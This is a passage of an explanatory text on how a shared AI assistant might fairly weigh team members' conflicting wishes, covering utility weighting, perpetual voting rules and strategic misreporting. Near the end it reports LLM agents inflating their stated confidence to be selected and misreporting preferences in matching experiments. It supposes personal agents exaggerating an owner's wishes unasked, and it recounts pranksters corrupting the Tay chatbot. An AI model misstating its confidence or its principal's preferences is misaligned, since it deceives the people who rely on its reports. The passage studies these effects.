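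Most disputes in a team concern ordinary things like deadlines and meeting times, so Harsanyi's optimism seems reasonable here. But an assistant often has only a few lines of text to go on, and some people write "this won't work for me" when they mean they would slightly prefer something else. The assistant could rescale everyone's utilities so that each member's best option is 10 and worst is 0, but this would treat a member who barely minds the meeting time the same as one who would have to miss collecting a child from school. Asking members how much they care would be better, though it gives them a reason to exaggerate.

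Even perfect measurements would not determine the weights. For AI development in general, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that the people affected should decide democratically how much each group counts, perhaps through a council with expert advisers. A household could agree on the weights by discussing them. At work, the employer will usually set the weights, and members should at least be able to see them.

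### Members who expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. People who share an assistant often disagree about them, and over a series of decisions this disagreement affects the weight each person's wishes get.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two people who must agree on a plan for a machine before it starts work. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan is better for one person without being worse for the other, when each judges the plans by their own beliefs. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green.

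If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, though neither cares about the colour. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) prove that a robot which maximises a sum with fixed weights cannot give both of them this expectation, so the weights have to depend on what the robot sees.

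*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) applies the general rule. After each observation, the machine multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that person's beliefs gave to everything observed so far. It also uses each person's own beliefs to estimate how well an action would serve that person.

Before the work starts, a Pareto-optimal plan maximises w₁E₁ + w₂E₂, where E₁ and E₂ are the two people's expected utilities. Each expected utility is a sum, over every observation the machine might make, of the probability the person gives to that observation times their expected utility after it. Once the machine has observed o, only the terms for o matter, and in those terms the first person's expected utility has weight w₁P₁(o) and the second person's has weight w₂P₂(o).

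Suppose Ana and Ben share an assistant that orders parts. Ana expects the supplier to be late in 80 per cent of weeks and Ben in 50 per cent, and both treat each week as independent of the others. They start with equal weights, and the supplier is late in eight of the first ten weeks. Ana gave that exact record a probability of 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.00671. Ben gave it 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. This raises Ana's share of the total weight to 0.00671 ÷ (0.00671 + 0.00098), or about 87 per cent.

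Each week the supplier is late multiplies Ana's weight relative to Ben's by 1.6, and each week the supplier is on time multiplies that ratio by 0.4. If the supplier is late in four weeks out of five, Ana will have about 98 per cent of the weight after 20 weeks and more than 99.9 per cent after 50, leaving Ben with almost no influence within a year.

Much of this loss occurs because Ben never changes his forecast. Suppose he had instead treated every rate of lateness from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely at the start. He would still have given even odds for the first week, but he would have changed his forecast as the late deliveries came in. Ana would then have about 77 per cent of the weight after ten weeks and 88 per cent after 50. Before agreeing to such a plan, members would need to tell the assistant both their forecasts and how sure they are of them.

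### Whether Ben has a complaint

Ben accepted the plan because he expected to gain from it. He forecast that the supplier would be late about five times in ten, which would have given him 90 per cent of the weight. He would happily have accepted a bigger say and left Ana with a smaller one, so it seems fair that he should bear the loss. If he knowingly agreed to the rule, his later defeats also follow from it, and he is not being systematically ignored.

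This defence depends on what Ben knew. Critch assumes that the two people know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Ana had a friend at the supplier who told her about its problems, Ben was betting against information he didn't have. Critch leaves open how people should trade such information for influence over the machine.

Ben has a stronger complaint if the shift spreads to unrelated matters. The rule changes the weight of Ana's whole utility, so her better forecast about deliveries would also give her more say over the meeting time and the office temperature. Critch concedes that this is a little counterintuitive. After ten weeks, the team has good reason to trust Ana's forecasts more, but not to give Ben's comfort less weight.

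The assistant may also be able to settle the factual question without a bet. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, points out that such bets serve people badly when the machine knows more than they do. If the assistant has the supplier's delivery records for the past two years, it should show them to Ana and Ben before either stakes anything. Once they share a forecast, their weights stay fixed. Greaves also mentions Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont's view that people have the final say over their tastes but that their factual beliefs deserve less deference.

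Desai and colleagues warn that people who lose even a fair bet may be tempted to stop cooperating. They tested their rule on a small grid of squares with two goals. One simulated person wanted the machine to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that one move in five failed. In a run where every move worked, the machine headed for goal 2 for eight moves, then turned towards goal 1. The second person's expected reward stayed high until the turn and then fell sharply.

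In another run, the first move failed, and the person who had considered failure impossible immediately and permanently lost all their weight. People say "that supplier is never late" without meaning that the probability of a late delivery is exactly zero, so an assistant that took them literally could permanently disregard their wishes because of a figure of speech.

A team could limit the damage by applying the shift only to orders from the supplier and by never letting anyone's weight fall below, say, 25 per cent. Ana and Ben would give up some expected benefit, judged by their initial beliefs, but neither could lose all influence for the rest of the year because of one bad forecast.

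### Members with different patience

Differences in patience can make a group abandon its own plans. Suppose Priya has a discount factor of 0.9, meaning she multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.9 for each period she has to wait, and Dana has a discount factor of 0.5. Their assistant gives them equal weight and offers a choice between a benefit worth 10 now and one worth 13.8 a period later.

The benefit now is worth 10 each to Priya and Dana, for a total of 20. The later benefit is worth 13.8 × 0.9 = 12.42 to Priya and 13.8 × 0.5 = 6.9 to Dana, for a total of 19.32. The assistant therefore chooses the benefit now.

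If both benefits come one period later, the smaller one is worth 9 to Priya and 5 to Dana, or 14 in total. The larger one is worth 13.8 × 0.81 to Priya and 13.8 × 0.25 to Dana, or about 14.63 in total. The assistant therefore plans to wait for the larger benefit, but when the smaller one becomes available a period later, it faces the original choice and takes the smaller one. It reverses its plan even though Priya always preferred to wait and Dana always preferred not to.

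Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, show that this is a general problem. If people share the same utility for a benefit when it arrives but have different discount factors, any weighted sum that counts at least two of them leads to such reversals. The group discounts near delays more heavily than distant ones. In the example, the combined discount factor is 0.7 for the first period of waiting and about 0.76 for the next, and it approaches 0.9 for periods far ahead. Dana gives distant benefits almost no weight, so Priya's patience largely determines any plan about them.

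A team that uses its assistant for long-term plans would run into this problem more often than one that uses it to arrange next week. When the assistant plans one period ahead, its choice reverses only if the later benefit is worth between about 13.2 and 14.3. When it plans five periods ahead, the range widens to about 11.4 to 14.3.

Changing the welfare function does not easily solve this problem. Jackson and Yariv also prove that a group utility function that respects unanimous preferences and never produces such reversals must follow a single member's preferences. In their laboratory experiments, participants chose benefits for other people who had different discount factors. Three quarters of the participants favoured the present in this inconsistent way, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent over time. Human planners evidently have the same difficulty, so an assistant trained to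 imitate them would probably have it too.

Repeated reversals can leave an agent worse off. Pitis gives an example with the same two discount factors, in which an agent chooses each day between work and play. Playing once and then working forever has a value of 3.20, working forever has a value of 3.00, and playing forever has a value of 1.00. The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The next day it makes the same calculation and puts off work again, so it ends up playing forever, the plan it values least of the three. Pitis uses the example to describe one person who procrastinates, but applies the same mathematics to a household robot that serves a couple.

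### Keeping the plan by shifting the weights

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, dispute Jackson and Yariv's claim that groups must choose between a dictator and inconsistent plans. Jackson and Yariv assume that the group judges the future in the same way at every date. If the weights given to members' wishes can change over time, the group can keep to its plan. Each period, the assistant multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

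In the example, equal weights become about 64 per cent for Priya and 36 per cent for Dana after one period. With these weights, the assistant still prefers to wait for the 13.8 when the choice arrives. But Priya's weight relative to Dana's grows by a factor of 1.8 every period, so after 12 periods she has 99.9 per cent of the total. Dana loses influence because she is impatient, much as Ben lost his because he forecast badly.

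Millner and Heal defend this with the story of Ada and Bertha, 60-year-old twins who inherit a fortune. A planner gives each an equal share. Ada is impatient and spends hers much faster over the next ten years. A planner who weighed the sisters equally again when they turned 70 would want to move some of Bertha's remaining money to Ada, although Ada has already enjoyed her share. Shifting the weights prevents this transfer.

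The argument works well for a fixed sum of money that people divide once. It is less convincing for a team whose assistant faces new questions every month. Dana may have received more of the early benefits, but this does not mean she should have no say over a project nobody had thought of when the plan began. The original plan is weakened further when new members join or people change their minds. Pitis raises a similar worry about binding later generations to their ancestors' preferences.

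Pitis suggests a compromise called historical discounting. At each step, the assistant mixes the members' original weights with the weights that would keep the old plan consistent. If the old plan's weights make up 90 per cent of the mixture and the assistant uses Priya's discount factor for the group, Dana's share falls from a half and levels off near one sixth. Pitis also considers restarting from the original weights after a fixed number of steps. A team might do this every quarter, which would be easier to explain to Dana, but the group could abandon its plans at each restart.

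Whichever method the team chooses, the assistant has to remember what it has already done and what the weights were. Pitis proves that when members have different discount factors, no score that depends only on the current situation can keep plans consistent, treat options as equal whenever every member does, and count every member. An assistant that starts afresh each week could apply any of the four welfare functions correctly and still abandon its plans. If it keeps a record, it can at least tell Dana and Priya, before it takes the 10, that they agreed to wait and that neither has changed her mind.

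## Theory of taking turns across repeated decisions

An assistant that records who won past decisions can use the record to settle the next one. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) proposes a family of voting rules that work this way. Before each decision, members approve one or more options they would be content with. The rule then picks one option, usually giving more weight to members who have lost more often. Lackner's example is five friends who eat out every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian, so a fair result would be French food 60 per cent of the time.

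To follow these rules, the assistant needs only a list of what each member approved and what it chose, so it doesn't have to compare Dana's utility with Femi's.

### Chloe's turn

One of Lackner's rules gives each member a weight of 1/(1 + s), where s is that member's satisfaction count. An option's score is the total weight of the members who approve it, and the option with the highest score wins. The table applies the rule to the first five weeks of Ana, Ben and Chloe's dispute over the planning meeting. Ties go to the side that has won less often.

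| Week | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Score of X | Score of Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | X |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Y, on a tie |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | X |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | X |
| 5 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Y, on a tie |

Chloe wins again in weeks 8 and 11. She ends with four wins out of 12, exactly a third, and never loses more than two weeks in a row. If ties went to the majority instead, she would win weeks 3, 6, 9 and 12.

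If a lottery picked which member decided each week, Chloe would still win four times on average, but she would have about a 5 per cent chance of winning once or not at all. Lackner simulated 20 voters making 20 decisions and found that a random order of voters did worse than most of the rules that use past results.

A fixed rota, in which Ana, Ben and Chloe decide in turn, would also give Chloe a third of the weeks. But it ignores the preferences of everyone except the person whose turn it is. If two afternoon slots suit Chloe equally well and Ana can manage only one of them, the rota doesn't favour that one. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) compared seven rules in simulations, and a rota gave the lowest average satisfaction.

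### What the rules guarantee

Lackner tests the rules for three properties. Simple proportionality applies to groups in which each member approves one option and never changes their mind. If such a group makes as many decisions as it has members, each member should win as many as there are people who share their wish, counting themselves. In every three weeks, Chloe should win once, and Ana and Ben should win twice. A rule has bounded dry spells if the number of members sets a limit on how many decisions in a row anyone can lose. Independence of uncontroversial decisions means that a decision on which everyone approves the same single option has no effect on the other decisions.

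Lackner also gives each member a quota, roughly the number of wins they could fairly expect. With each decision, a member's quota grows by the share of members who approve the most popular option that this member also approves. Ana's quota grows by two thirds of a win each week and Chloe's by one third, so after 12 weeks their quotas are 8 and 4.

Three other rules use the record differently:

- Perpetual Quota sets each member's weight to the number of wins by which they are behind their quota, or to zero if they are not behind.
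- Perpetual Consensus starts everyone at a weight of 1 and adds 1 after each decision. The winners then share a cost equal to the number of members. Anyone whose weight is zero or less has no say in the next decision and pays nothing for it.
- Perpetual Phragmén, which Lackner and Maly (2023), in *Proportional Decisions in Perpetual Voting*, adapted from a nineteenth-century Swedish election method, treats each decision as a load of 1 that its supporters carry. It picks the option that leaves its supporters with the lightest load, counting what they already carry.

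With the same treatment of ties, Chloe wins in weeks 2, 5, 8 and 11 under all three rules. Under Perpetual Consensus, for example, Ana and Ben each gain 1 and lose 1.5 in the first week, which leaves them with 0.5 each and Chloe with 2. In the second week Chloe gains 1, wins, and loses 3, which takes her to zero. Ana and Ben win the third week, and everyone is back at 1.

The rules differ once wishes change or the members agree on something. In this table, n is the number of members.

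| Rule | Simple proportionality | Independence of uncontroversial decisions | Length of dry spell it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + s) | Yes | No | None |
| Perpetual Quota | Yes | Yes | None |
| Perpetual Consensus | Yes | Yes, while all weights are positive | (n² + 3n)/4 |
| Perpetual Phragmén | Yes | No | 2n − 1 |

In a group of three, both Consensus and Phragmén rule out five defeats in a row. In a team of ten, Phragmén rules out 19 in a row and Consensus 33, so at one decision a week, a losing streak can still mean a wait of several months under either rule.

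The 1/(1 + s) rule doesn't limit how long a member can go without winning, because old wins count against them forever. Suppose Chloe and Ana side against Ben in 30 weekly decisions, winning 20 and losing 10. If Ana and Ben then side against Chloe, she loses the next 27 decisions, which takes about half a year. By then her quota is 29, but she has won only 20.

Failing the independence test can be just as harmful. Suppose the three colleagues also make one unanimous decision after each dispute, and the assistant counts it as a win for everyone. By week 4, Ana and Ben have six wins each and Chloe has three, so X beats Y by 2/7 to 1/4. X keeps winning, so Chloe loses all 12 disputes. The same happens under Perpetual Phragmén, because each unanimous decision evens out the loads and removes the priority she had gained for the next dispute. The limit on dry spells doesn't help her, since it also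 counts every unanimous decision as a win.

Perpetual Consensus usually leaves the weights unchanged after a unanimous decision, because each of the three members gains 1 and loses 1. Lackner lists it as passing the independence test, but the definition has a gap. Chloe's weight is zero after each win, so the rule deducts nothing from it for the unanimous decision that follows, and her weight recovers too soon. She would win six of the 12 disputes instead of four. An assistant can avoid all these problems by updating its record only after contested decisions.

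Lackner and Maly also examine closed groups, whose members always want the same thing and never approve anything an outsider approves. Perpetual Phragmén guarantees each closed group at least its proportional share of decisions, rounded down, while Perpetual Consensus guarantees that no closed group gets more than its share, rounded up. The 1/(1 + s) rule guarantees neither. Suppose four colleagues want different things in three decisions, and three of them win once each. Those three now have a weight of 0.5 each, so if they agree on the fourth decision, their combined weight of 1.5 beats the fourth colleague's 1. The fourth colleague has then lost all four decisions, although their proportional share was one win.

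No rule can always give every individual their quota. *Beyond Proportional Individual Guarantees for Binary Perpetual Voting* (Gafni and Golan, 2024) illustrates this with four people and two yes-or-no questions. One person wants yes to both, one wants no to both, one wants yes only to the first, and one wants yes only to the second. Everyone's quota is one win, but whatever the group decides, one person loses on both questions.

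Gafni and Golan's rule for three people facing yes-or-no questions is easier to explain than any of the others. The assistant counts how many times each person has disagreed with the other two. The majority wins the first two times Chloe stands alone, Chloe wins the third time, and the cycle repeats. Her past wins alongside Ana don't count against her, and nobody can lose more than four contested decisions in a row. Two people can simply alternate. Gafni and Golan also prove that with seven or more people, no rule that decides questions as they arrive can always keep the guarantee this one gives to three.

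For a larger team worried about ignoring someone, Perpetual Phragmén is probably the best starting point because it protects a minimum share. Perpetual Consensus is easier to adjust when the team changes.

### Groups that agree only some of the time

Chandak and colleagues study guarantees for any group whose members sometimes agree, because most teams don't split into fixed camps. Under proportional justified representation, if half the members can agree on an option in half of the decisions, at least a quarter of all decisions should please someone in that group. More generally, this minimum is the group's share of the members multiplied by the share of decisions on which it agrees.

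This guarantee can leave each person with few decisions they like. Suppose two of four members could agree on every one of eight decisions. The guarantee requires that four decisions please at least one of the two, so the assistant could meet it by pleasing one with two decisions and the other with two different ones. Extended justified representation rules this out by requiring that at least one of them like four of the decisions.

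Perpetual Phragmén meets the weaker standard while handling decisions one at a time. Chandak and colleagues cite a proof by Elkind and others that no rule can meet the stronger standard without information about members' future wishes, even if the number of decisions is known in advance.

The Method of Equal Shares can fall short of the stronger standard when a group agrees early and disagrees later. It gives every member a budget of 1 and charges an option's supporters for each decision they win. With eight people and 16 decisions, each decision costs 0.5. Suppose three people agree on the first ten decisions and then want three different things, while the other five always agree with one another. The five can pay 0.1 each, less than each of the three would have to pay, so they win the first ten decisions and run out of money. The three still have their full budgets but no longer agree on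 anything, so each can buy only two decisions, while the standard requires at least one of them to win three. An assistant that had known they would soon disagree could have given them some of the earlier decisions.

If the assistant knows everyone's wishes in advance, it can use Proportional Approval Voting. A member's first win adds 1 to a plan's score, the second adds 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. The plan with the highest total meets the stronger standard. Chandak and colleagues tried the method on ballots from American elections, treating each local race or ballot measure as one decision. In Colorado, it spread satisfaction more evenly than choosing the most popular option each time, while barely lowering the average. But those voters settled everything on one day, so the result is not evidence of how colleagues would react to losing now in return for a win in two months.

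*Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) opens with an AI assistant planning a week of activities for a group. It gives an efficient way to find plans that meet an even stronger standard, which also counts partial agreement. Suppose six people in a group of ten face four decisions, and the most of them who can agree on one option are four, three, three and two. These numbers total 12, and dividing by the ten people in the whole group gives 1.2, so at least one of the six must get an option they support at least once. Teh's method can also check a finished plan and identify a group that got too little.

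A household assistant could therefore ask everyone about next month's meals before choosing any. An assistant that handles requests as people post them in a chat can't do this, though it could still settle the regular items together once a month.

### How few defeats a rule can promise

Chloe still loses eight of the 12 weeks under every proportional rule. Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025) ask in *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* when a rule can ensure that nobody loses often. If two people never accept the same option, one of them must lose at least half the time. When each decision is between two options, the answer depends on the conflict number, which is the most times any one pair of members has no option they both accept.

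If the conflict number stays very small as the decisions accumulate, some strategy keeps each member's defeats growing at roughly the square root of the number of decisions, so four times as many decisions would bring only about twice as many defeats. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that such a strategy exists but give no quick way to compute it. They also describe a practical rule, which multiplies a member's weight by a number slightly above 1 after each defeat and picks the option that adds least to the total weight. Under this rule, eight times as many decisions bring about four times as many defeats. These results describe growth over a long series and don't give the number of defeats to expect in 12 weeks.

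Majority rule can fail badly even when conflicts are rare. In a hypothetical team of 25, Chloe accepts only the afternoon. Each week for 12 weeks, a different pair of colleagues accepts only the morning, and the other 22 accept either. The morning wins by 24 approvals to 23 every week, so Chloe loses 12 times and nobody else loses. If the assistant always chose the afternoon, Chloe would never lose and each colleague would lose once.

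No rule can do this for Ana, Ben and Chloe, because Chloe and Ana never accept the same time. Their assistant might help more by asking whether each of them could tolerate a third slot, such as midday, than by refining the rotation.

### Members who are away and members who join late

The rules assume that every member states a view on every decision. Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, simulated what happens when some don't. Each run had 20 voters, 14 in a majority group and six in a minority, who made 50 decisions with five options each. When the software treated absent voters as approving nothing, dry spells grew longer under all three main rules. Influence also became more unequal under Perpetual Quota and Perpetual Consensus, though not under Perpetual Phragmén.

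Members build up claims while they are absent. Suppose Chloe is on leave for the first four weeks and the assistant uses the 1/(1 + s) rule. When she returns, Ana and Ben have four wins each and she has none, so she wins three of the next four weeks. This share is too generous if the four morning meetings didn't affect her, but it would be reasonable if the team had spent those weeks choosing software that she must now use.

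Shah and colleagues' remedy is an artificial delegate, a model that learns from one member's past approvals and votes only on that member's behalf. With delegates, dry spells and inequality stayed close to their levels under full attendance until voters missed more than about half the decisions. Beyond that point, the delegates had too few votes to learn from. But the simulated voters had fixed tastes and chose by nearly the same formula the delegates used to predict their votes. People who change their minds over months would be harder to represent.

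An assistant should therefore leave an absent member's record unchanged when a decision doesn't affect them. When a decision does affect them, the assistant should ask them beforehand if it can, and use a delegate only for familiar, reversible choices. The member should be able to see how the delegate voted and correct it.

Newcomers raise a similar problem. If Dev joins Ana, Ben and Chloe after week 12 with a satisfaction count of zero, the 1/(1 + s) rule gives him a weight of 1. The other three have won 8, 8 and 4 times, so their combined weight is about 0.42. Dev could beat all three together twice in a row and win three of his first five decisions. Starting him at their average count would be too harsh, because he would lose 16 times before winning against all three.

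Perpetual Consensus can fix this by starting a newcomer at a weight of 1, which gives them no advantage or disadvantage because weights normally average 1. If Dev then disagreed with all three colleagues every week, he would win one week in four. The rule can also freeze a member's weight during leave and divide the weight deducted for each decision among those who remain.

### Large decisions and strong wishes

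Because these rules count wins, they give a choice of lunch venue the same weight as a decision about redundancies. Perpetual Consensus can account for the difference if the team assigns each decision a size. For a decision of size 5, everyone gains 5 instead of 1, and the winners share a deduction of 15 instead of 3. If Ana and Ben win such a decision in the first week, Chloe wins the next three ordinary ones, and Ana and Ben win the one after that. The five decisions have a total size of 9, and Chloe's wins account for 3 of that, again a third.

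The team should agree on how big each decision is before anyone knows who will win it, perhaps by sorting decisions into small, medium and large. Spending decisions can be measured by the amount of money involved. Lackner, Maly and Rey (2021), in *Fairness in Long-Term Participatory Budgeting*, study budgets that a community votes on year after year, and judge fairness by how equally different groups benefit in the long run. But winning any number of small decisions, such as where to have lunch, can't make up for losing a job. Lackner also warns that the case for these rules may not hold in high-stakes politics. Teams should keep decisions that are large and hard to reverse out of the rotation and discuss each one on its merits.

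Members may also care about the same matter more at some times than at others. Suppose Chloe has hospital appointments on the mornings of weeks 3, 6, 9 and 12 and only mildly prefers afternoons in the other weeks. The rotation gives her weeks 2, 5, 8 and 11, so she gets her preferred time for a third of the meetings but misses every one that clashes with her appointments.

If the team knows the schedule, the best repair is to let Chloe choose which four weeks she wants. If it doesn't, she could tell the assistant to skip her turn and save her claim for later. Lackner suggests a similar compromise, in which the group follows the members who consider a decision critical and gives more priority in future to those who yielded. To discourage exaggeration, the assistant should reduce a member's later influence somewhat each time they call a decision critical.

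### Matters that should not rotate

Taking turns is the wrong way to settle some disagreements. If Femi says the shop's card payments are unsafe and Dana wants to open anyway, the fact that Dana lost recent decisions is no reason to open. The assistant should first remove any option that breaks a safety limit or the law, then apply the rotation to the remaining options. In this case, those could be opening with invoices and waiting for the tests.

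It should also leave successful safety objections out of the satisfaction count. Otherwise, each time Femi stopped a dangerous release, he would lose influence over meeting times and office space. After a few months he might hesitate to report a fault.

An unlimited veto would let Femi block any release he disliked, and Gafni and Golan note that vetoes can stall decisions indefinitely. The team could let him stop a release for a fixed period, such as three days, while a named person reviews the evidence.

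Members with unequal authority need a different adjustment, because the rules initially treat everyone as equals. Chandak and colleagues suggest using proportional rules for coalition governments, whose parties have different strengths. A team could similarly count Dana as two voters and Priya and Femi as one each. If each of them accepted only their own date, Perpetual Consensus would give Dana six of 12 deadlines and Priya and Femi three each.

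But decisions within one member's agreed area of authority shouldn't rotate. The team should take turns only on matters that belong to nobody, such as meeting times, shared chores or the order of equally urgent tasks. Extra votes make sense only where the team has agreed that seniority should count in these matters too. Each member's share of the votes is then roughly the share of disputes they should expect to win when they stand alone. If Femi has one vote in four, he should win about a quarter of those disputes. If he wins far fewer over many months, his lower rank doesn't explain the shortfall, because the votes already account for it.

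## Theory of members who misstate what they want

An assistant that balances team members' wishes has to find out what those wishes are, usually by asking. Members can then often get more of what they want by exaggerating. Nobody would gain by misleading the assistant if one person, such as Dana, decided everything.

In the dispute over the spare week, the assistant picks repairs only when it adds up honest scores, and that plan is worth 2 to Dana. Suppose she instead reports 0 for the two plans that are mostly repairs and 10 for the other two, while Priya and Femi stay honest. The totals become 19 for repairs only, 15 for repairs and a short demonstration, 21 for the split week and 13 for the demonstration only. The assistant now splits the week, so Dana gets a plan worth 5 to her instead of 2, but the team's true total falls from 21 to 16.

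The worst-off rule is also easy to exploit. With honest scores it splits the week, but if Priya reports 0 for every plan except her favourite, repairs only, the rule picks her favourite. If all three members report 10 for their favourite and 0 for the rest, adding up the scores amounts to a majority vote. The assistant then can't tell how much each person cares, which was the reason for asking for scores.

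### Gibbard's theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that this problem has no general solution. His theorem covers rules that don't use chance and can produce at least three different outcomes, when members may have any preferences among them. Unless one member can dictate the result, somebody will sometimes need to guess what the others will report before choosing their own best report, so honesty can't always be the best policy for everyone. In 1978 Gibbard extended the result to rules that use chance. The only exceptions are lotteries over rules that each either allow only two outcomes or leave the choice to one person. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) shows that the theorem also covers machines that learn what several people want by watching them.

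Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are choosing between a museum, a walk and a cooking class for an away day. Each names one activity, the most popular wins, and a lottery settles ties. Chloe's utility is 0.5 for the class, 0.4 for the walk and 0.1 for the museum. If Ana names the museum, Ben names the walk and Chloe names the class, there is a three-way tie and Chloe's expected utility is 0.33. If Chloe names the walk instead, it wins and she gets 0.4. Her best answer depends on what the others name, because if Ben had named the class, she should have named it too.

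The theorem does not apply to some decisions in which members' preferences follow a simple pattern. In the dispute over the June deadline, each person likes a date less the further it is from their own choice. If the assistant asks for dates and picks the middle one, 15 June, Dana, who wants 1 June, can't gain by naming an earlier date, because the middle date stays the same. If the assistant took the average instead, she could move the deadline to 10 June by naming 17 May. The middle answer is therefore a good choice for a single question about a date or an amount.

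### Learning from what members do

Fickinger and colleagues look to people's actions for honest evidence of what they want. An assistance game is a model in which a machine tries to serve a person's goals, which only the person knows at first. Their version has several people, each of whom first does some work for themselves. The machine watches, infers what each of them values, and then acts to maximise the sum of their utilities. Each person may therefore choose their work partly to mislead it.

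Suppose Ana and Ben share an assistant that learns how long weekly reports should be from the ones they write. Ana likes two pages and Ben likes six. If both write what they like, the assistant settles on the average, four pages. But Ben can get six by writing ten. Fickinger and colleagues show that a widely used family of learning methods has this weakness because it matches the average of what people demonstrate. With N people, a person's best false demonstration is N times what they want minus the sum of what the others demonstrate, or as close to that as they can manage. A computer can calculate this quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't prevent people from misstating what they want.

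But Ben has to write the ten pages. In the model, each person maximises β times the value of their own work plus the value of what the machine does afterwards, so a higher β means their own work matters more to them. Suppose each of the three colleagues first spends an afternoon on the activity they name, and that afternoon matters to them as much as the away day, so β is 1. Naming the class is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 to Chloe and naming the walk is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she names the class. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that, under this voting rule, a person might gain from lying for a third of all possible sets of utilities when β is 0, but for only a ninth when β is 1.

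A setting is called "collegial" when people get enough of their benefits from their own actions. If every choice is worth a whole number from 0 to M, honesty is always best when β, the weight on these direct benefits, is greater than M. Someone who chooses anything worse than their favourite loses at least β in direct benefit, and the machine's response can change their benefit by at most M. If utilities can be fractions, β must exceed M divided by the smallest gap between anyone's favourite and a worse option.

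Few shared assistants could meet this condition. On a scale from 0 to 10, β must be above 10, so if every report matters equally, members would have to write more than ten reports for each one the assistant writes. In an earlier paper with the same title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out that the more often the machine acts, the less people's own work matters. An assistant that watches a team for a fortnight and then acts for a year gives members a strong reason to distort their work during that fortnight.

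### Why chat messages are different

Chat messages take almost no effort to write. Chloe can say in a few seconds that mornings are impossible for her, whether or not it is true, so β is close to 0 and Gibbard's theorem applies. In 2016, pranksters on Twitter took less than 24 hours to teach Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks have consequences.

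Team members usually write under their own names, but this mainly deters lies that colleagues can detect, and nobody can check how much Chloe dislikes mornings. The meetings she misses are better evidence than what she says, though she might reasonably object if the assistant studied her attendance to test her honesty.

The same incentive can affect training. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), people who rate a model's answers can gain by misreporting their preferences once they understand how the developer combines the ratings.

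Software may also exaggerate on members' behalf. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) fixed language-model agents' answers and then asked how confident the agents were in them. When selection depended on reported confidence, the agents reported confidence 0.218 higher than under a neutral request, and 95.8 per cent of those eligible crossed the selection cut-off. A score that penalised inaccurate confidence reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6 per cent still crossed the cut-off.

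In experiments reported in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), some LLM agents often misreported their preferences under an easily manipulated matching rule, and usually got a match at least as good as before. Under a subtler rule, misreporting often left them worse off. A personal agent that speaks for its owner to a team's assistant might therefore exaggerate what its owner wants without being asked, and sometimes leave the owner worse off.

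### Pretending to lose

When an assistant gives priority to members who have lost before, members can gain by pretending to lose. Suppose the assistant orders lunch for Ana, Ben and Chloe each week before it settles their dispute over the planning meeting, and all three like the same café. It applies the 1/(1 + s) rule and updates the satisfaction counts only after contested decisions. If everyone is honest, lunch never affects the counts, and Chloe wins four of the 12 disputes.

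Now suppose Chloe pretends to want a different café in week 1. Ana and Ben outvote her, so she still gets the lunch she wanted, but the assistant records a win for each of them and none for her. The table shows what happens if she does this again in week 2 and every second week after that.

| Week | Chloe's lunch request | Ana and Ben's weight each | Chloe's weight | Scores for X and Y | Meeting |
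|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False | 1/2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | Y, on a tie |
| 2 | False | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 and 1/2 | X |
| 3 | Honest | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | Y, on a tie |
| 4 | False | 1/5 | 1/3 | 2/5 and 1/3 | X |
| 5 | Honest | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 and 1/3 | Y, on a tie |

Chloe wins every odd week, or six of the 12 disputes. If she lied about lunch every week, though, she would have enough weight to win in weeks 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the assistant would order from the café she didn't want. Those unwanted wins would count against her, and she would win only four meetings, no more than if she had been honest.

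Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023), in *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, call this tactic free-riding. They prove that it can work under the 1/(1 + s) rule and every other rule in two large families, except the one that maximises the total number of wins. They also prove that it can backfire under the 1/(1 + s) rule, and that working out whether it will help is computationally hard in general, even for someone who knows everyone's future wishes. In their simulations, it helped the free-rider more often than it hurt, but the risk was significant. These obstacles probably protect a team of three less well than a large club with a varied agenda, because Chloe has the same argument every week and knows how her colleagues will vote.

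An assistant can make free-riding harder by collecting everyone's wishes before it shows any of them. It can also count losses separately for each subject, so that pretending to lose over lunch earns no influence over meetings. But Chloe could then no longer honestly give way on lunch in return for more say over meetings.

### Honest rules and proportional rules

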